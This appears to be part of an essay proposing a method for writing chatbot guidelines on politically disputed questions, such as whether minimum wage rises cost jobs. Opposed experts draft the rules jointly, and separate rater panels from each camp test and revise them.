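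Forum AI evaluates other companies' models. In its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall claims that the company has assembled a bipartisan team of advisers with experience in intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy. Forum AI's software learns from the advisers' judgements on disputed claims, and the company uses it to assess how leading models handle politics and breaking news.

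This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Hall is an adviser to the company. He does not name the experts, explain how they resolve disagreements or report how well the software reproduces their judgements. A bipartisan team could write criteria together, or its members could score answers separately and staff could average the results. The second would only be a balanced panel of experts. To make its claim easier to check, Forum AI could publish how often experts from opposed camps agreed before discussion and how accurately its software predicted their judgements on new cases.

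### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Opponents can write guidelines together without settling their whole dispute. Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage could both accept the rule "An answer should state the size of the wage rise that a study examined." One thinks people use frightening predictions about large rises to argue against small ones, while the other thinks people use reassuring studies of small rises to defend large ones. Each wants the rule because they expect it to expose the other side's mistakes, and it may expose mistakes on both sides.

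Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend it to researchers who disagree about whether AI's present harms or its long-term dangers deserve more attention. They argue that it is most useful when a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. They also compare the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice.

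A chatbot developer is in a similar situation, because users ask about the minimum wage every day and economists may still be arguing about it in twenty years. A shared rule lets the developer improve answers now, and each side has its own reason to defend the rule if someone tries to weaken it.

Stix and Maas warn that people may agree only on something vague. Their example is the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which almost anyone could accept and interpret as they like. They contrast it with a scheme that certifies AI products using specific safety tests, so that a company knows what to do. "Be balanced on the minimum wage" is vague in the same way. One writer may take it to mean equal space for each side, and the other, space in proportion to the evidence.

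Anthis and colleagues first had AI agents representing simulated people write policy statements about governing large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents had already agreed. Disagreement lasted longer when the researchers switched to budgets, where giving more to one priority meant giving less to another. AI agents may be more agreeable than people, but developers should still be suspicious of quick agreement on general wording.

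OpenAI reports a more encouraging experience with the Model Spec. Its staff found they could often reach real consensus, especially when they wrote down trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. The Model Spec also includes short examples of answers that comply with a rule and answers that violate it, usually for requests where the right answer is hard to judge. Opponents can use examples like these to test whether they agree on what a rule means, since two writers may accept the same rule but disagree about which of two answers satisfies it.

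Even a precise agreement can fail when circumstances change. Rules that two economists wrote for modest increases in the minimum wage might not help when a state doubles it. Stix and Maas therefore treat such agreements as stopgaps, and point out that settling on one too early can cut short a discussion that would have led to something better. Joint guidelines should have a review date and a list of events that would trigger an earlier review.

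### A proposal built from tested parts

In these trials, no group of selected opponents wrote guidelines together, tested them on both camps and revised them. The design proposed below combines these steps. Researchers or developers have tried most of its parts separately, usually for other purposes.

1. Choose writers who hold opposed positions on the question itself. Stray and colleagues' survey suggests that party is a poor guide to this on some issues.
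2. Separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The researchers who reviewed bias in academic science reached joint conclusions by dividing one charged question into six areas.
3. Have each writer restate the other's case until the other accepts the restatement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had people score how well an answer represented their view, and the writers could use a similar scale.
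4. Agree on what evidence would count, and have a trusted arbiter record the agreement, as researchers do in an adversarial collaboration.
5. Write the rules together, with examples of answers that pass and answers that fail, as in OpenAI's Model Spec.
6. Have separate panels from the opposed camps apply the draft to the same answers. Resnick and colleagues compared liberal and conservative raters in this way.
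7. Revise the rules where the two panels' ratings diverge, then test them again. OpenAI used differences between people's rankings and its own rules to find possible changes.
8. Publish the rules together with any dissents. Mellers and colleagues likewise let each side write a separate discussion when a joint one would hide a disagreement.

The third step has the weakest support. It's easy to ask people to rate a summary of their views, but the studies described here don't show that restating an opponent's case leads to better rules. The design as a whole is also untested, and its parts may not work together even if each works on its own.

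### Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?

Suppose a developer wants guidelines for this question and recruits two economists who think typical minimum-wage increases eliminate many jobs, two who think they eliminate few, and an arbiter all four trust. A Democrat and a Republican would be a worse choice, because they might agree about employment and disagree only about whether government should set wages.

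The economists first agree on what the question means. After a wage rise, a state can gain jobs and still have fewer than it would have had otherwise. They decide that "cost jobs" means fewer jobs than there would have been without the rise, and that answers should treat shorter working hours separately. They also set aside the question of whether higher pay for many workers justifies lost jobs for a few. The guidelines will allow a chatbot to describe that trade-off but not to settle it. (For answers about the trade-off itself, the developer could look for maximum equal approval.)

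Next, each side restates the other's case. The economists who expect few job losses might write that employers buy less labour when it costs more, that inexperienced workers lose out first, and that studies covering only a year or two miss slow changes such as automation. The economists who expect many job losses might write that employers with few competitors can pay workers less than their work is worth, so a minimum wage can raise pay without reducing employment, and that better pay makes workers less likely to quit. If either side says its best argument is missing, its opponents try again.

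Next, the economists agree on what evidence to accept. They might accept a study only if it compares places that raised the wage with similar places that didn't, shows that employment in both had followed similar trends beforehand, and reports how uncertain its estimate is. The arbiter records these criteria and has someone outside the dispute apply them to every study the economists can find.

This step is harder than in an ordinary adversarial collaboration, because these economists already know which studies each criterion would exclude. As a partial remedy, they could first try the criteria on studies of a subject where neither side has a stake, such as the effect of sugar taxes on soft drink sales. If a criterion leads to obviously bad choices there, they should change it before returning to wages.

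They then write the rules and examples. The table shows four possible answers and how the draft might judge them.

| Answer | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. If labour costs more, employers buy less of it." | Fails | Uses theory to settle a question that the studies were designed to answer |
| "No. Research has disproved that." | Fails | Ignores the size of the rise and any qualifying study that found losses |
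| "Economists disagree, and both sides make good points." | Fails | True, but leaves out what the studies found |
| An answer that gives the range of estimates from the qualifying studies, where most of them lie, and the size of the wage rises involved | Passes | Lets the reader see how strong the evidence is and what it covers |

The third judgement matters because a panel chosen to reward balance might give that answer a high score. The fourth avoids a verdict the evidence can't support, but doesn't require the chatbot to treat the two sides as equal. If nine tenths of the qualifying estimates were close to zero, the chatbot would have to report that.

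The developer now recruits 40 raters who believe that minimum wage rises cost many jobs and 40 who believe they cost few. Each panel applies the draft to the same 30 answers, scoring them from 0 to 10 without seeing the other panel's scores. If individual scores on an answer have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two panels' averages has a standard error of

√(4/40 + 4/40) ≈ 0.45

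A gap of less than about 0.9 points on an answer could therefore easily be due to chance. If the developer investigates only gaps of at least 1 point, chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such gap among the 30 answers.

Suppose one answer describes the job losses in most studies as "small", and the panels give it average scores of 8 and 4. Their comments show that one panel took "small" to mean a fraction of a percent of all jobs, while the other was thinking of several thousand people out of work. The economists replace the disputed word with a rule that answers must give both the number and the percentage of jobs lost. The developer tests the new draft with new raters and new answers, because the first group now knows what the dispute was about.

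The panels may still disagree about some answers, such as those that rely on studies lasting less than three years. If the economists also disagree about these, they should leave out the rule on such studies and publish both positions. They can instruct raters in the guidelines not to reward or penalise an answer for taking either position, as long as it mentions the disagreement.

The easiest way for a revision to make two panels agree is to remove whatever provoked them, including true statements. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, as Resnick and colleagues' results for political articles showed. The developer should therefore include some answers whose accuracy it can check, such as statements about the current legal minimum wage in various states. It should reject any revision that brings the panels closer together but makes them worse at spotting false answers.

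This is a lot of work for one question, and many disputed topics don't justify it, but a developer could reuse some of the results. For example, the rule about giving both numbers and percentages would also improve answers about immigration or crime.

### Who picks the opponents?

A developer could control the outcome by choosing a forceful writer for one side and a timid one for the other. The simulated discussions suggest that this mismatch could affect the text even if both writers had equally good arguments. Having the writers take turns writing the first draft might help. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each participant may speak, though they have not tested this.

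Letting each camp nominate its own writer would reduce the developer's power, but someone would still have to decide who speaks for the camp. Advocacy groups could do it, but they might prefer a loyal writer to a careful one.

For a better check, the developer could ask the raters on each panel whether their side's writers stated its case fairly and defended it well, and replace any writer whom most raters on their own side reject. This would catch a token opponent, but it could also punish a writer who had honestly conceded a point. The raters should therefore judge the restatement of their case before they see what the writers agreed on.

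### Views that neither side holds

Dividing people into two camps leaves some out. Someone might think the minimum wage affects prices more than jobs, or that its effect depends so much on the local economy that a national answer is useless. On a factual question, one of these views may be correct even if hardly anyone holds it.

Adding groups makes agreement harder. Under the formula for the public constitution, a statement that two groups favour equally needs about 85 percent support in each to pass. With three groups and the same cut-off, it would need about 90 percent in each. A statement with 85 percent support in two groups and 60 percent in a third would score 0.43, too low to pass.

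Recruiting a representative sample would not fully solve the problem either. Moats and Ganguly point out that the people most affected can get too little attention in such samples, and suggest involving specific communities. For the minimum wage, these could include teenagers looking for a first job and owners of small restaurants. They may know about effects that economists have not measured, such as unpaid overtime, even if they can't estimate how common those effects are.

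An easier safeguard would be to publish the draft and invite objections before testing it. The writers would have to answer each objection that included evidence, and the arbiter could require a change if their answer was poor. Nobody would get a veto just for holding an unusual view, and a specialist with good data could be heard without belonging to a large group.

### When opponents share a mistake

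The most serious weakness is that both sides can be wrong in the same way. Suppose all four economists trust payroll records, which leave out workers paid in cash. If a higher minimum wage pushes some employers to pay in cash, the records will show lost jobs where people are still working. The economists would see no reason to question the records. Both panels would follow the same rule and give similar scores, so comparing the scores would not show that the rule needs revising.

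The questions with known answers would not reveal this mistake either, unless one of them depended on the same records. An outside reviewer from another field might notice it, such as a labour inspector who knows about cash payments from experience.

The developer could also have the economists predict the effects of minimum wage rises that governments have announced but not yet introduced. Each would write down an estimate, and the arbiter would later compare it with what happened. The arbiter should use data that the studies behind the guidelines didn't use, such as household surveys, which ask people whether they are working and can therefore pick up some jobs that employers don't report. One state's results would prove little, because a recession or a new factory could affect employment more than the minimum wage did. But if the predictions were wrong in the same direction across many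 states, the developer would have good reason to reconsider rules that both sides had accepted.
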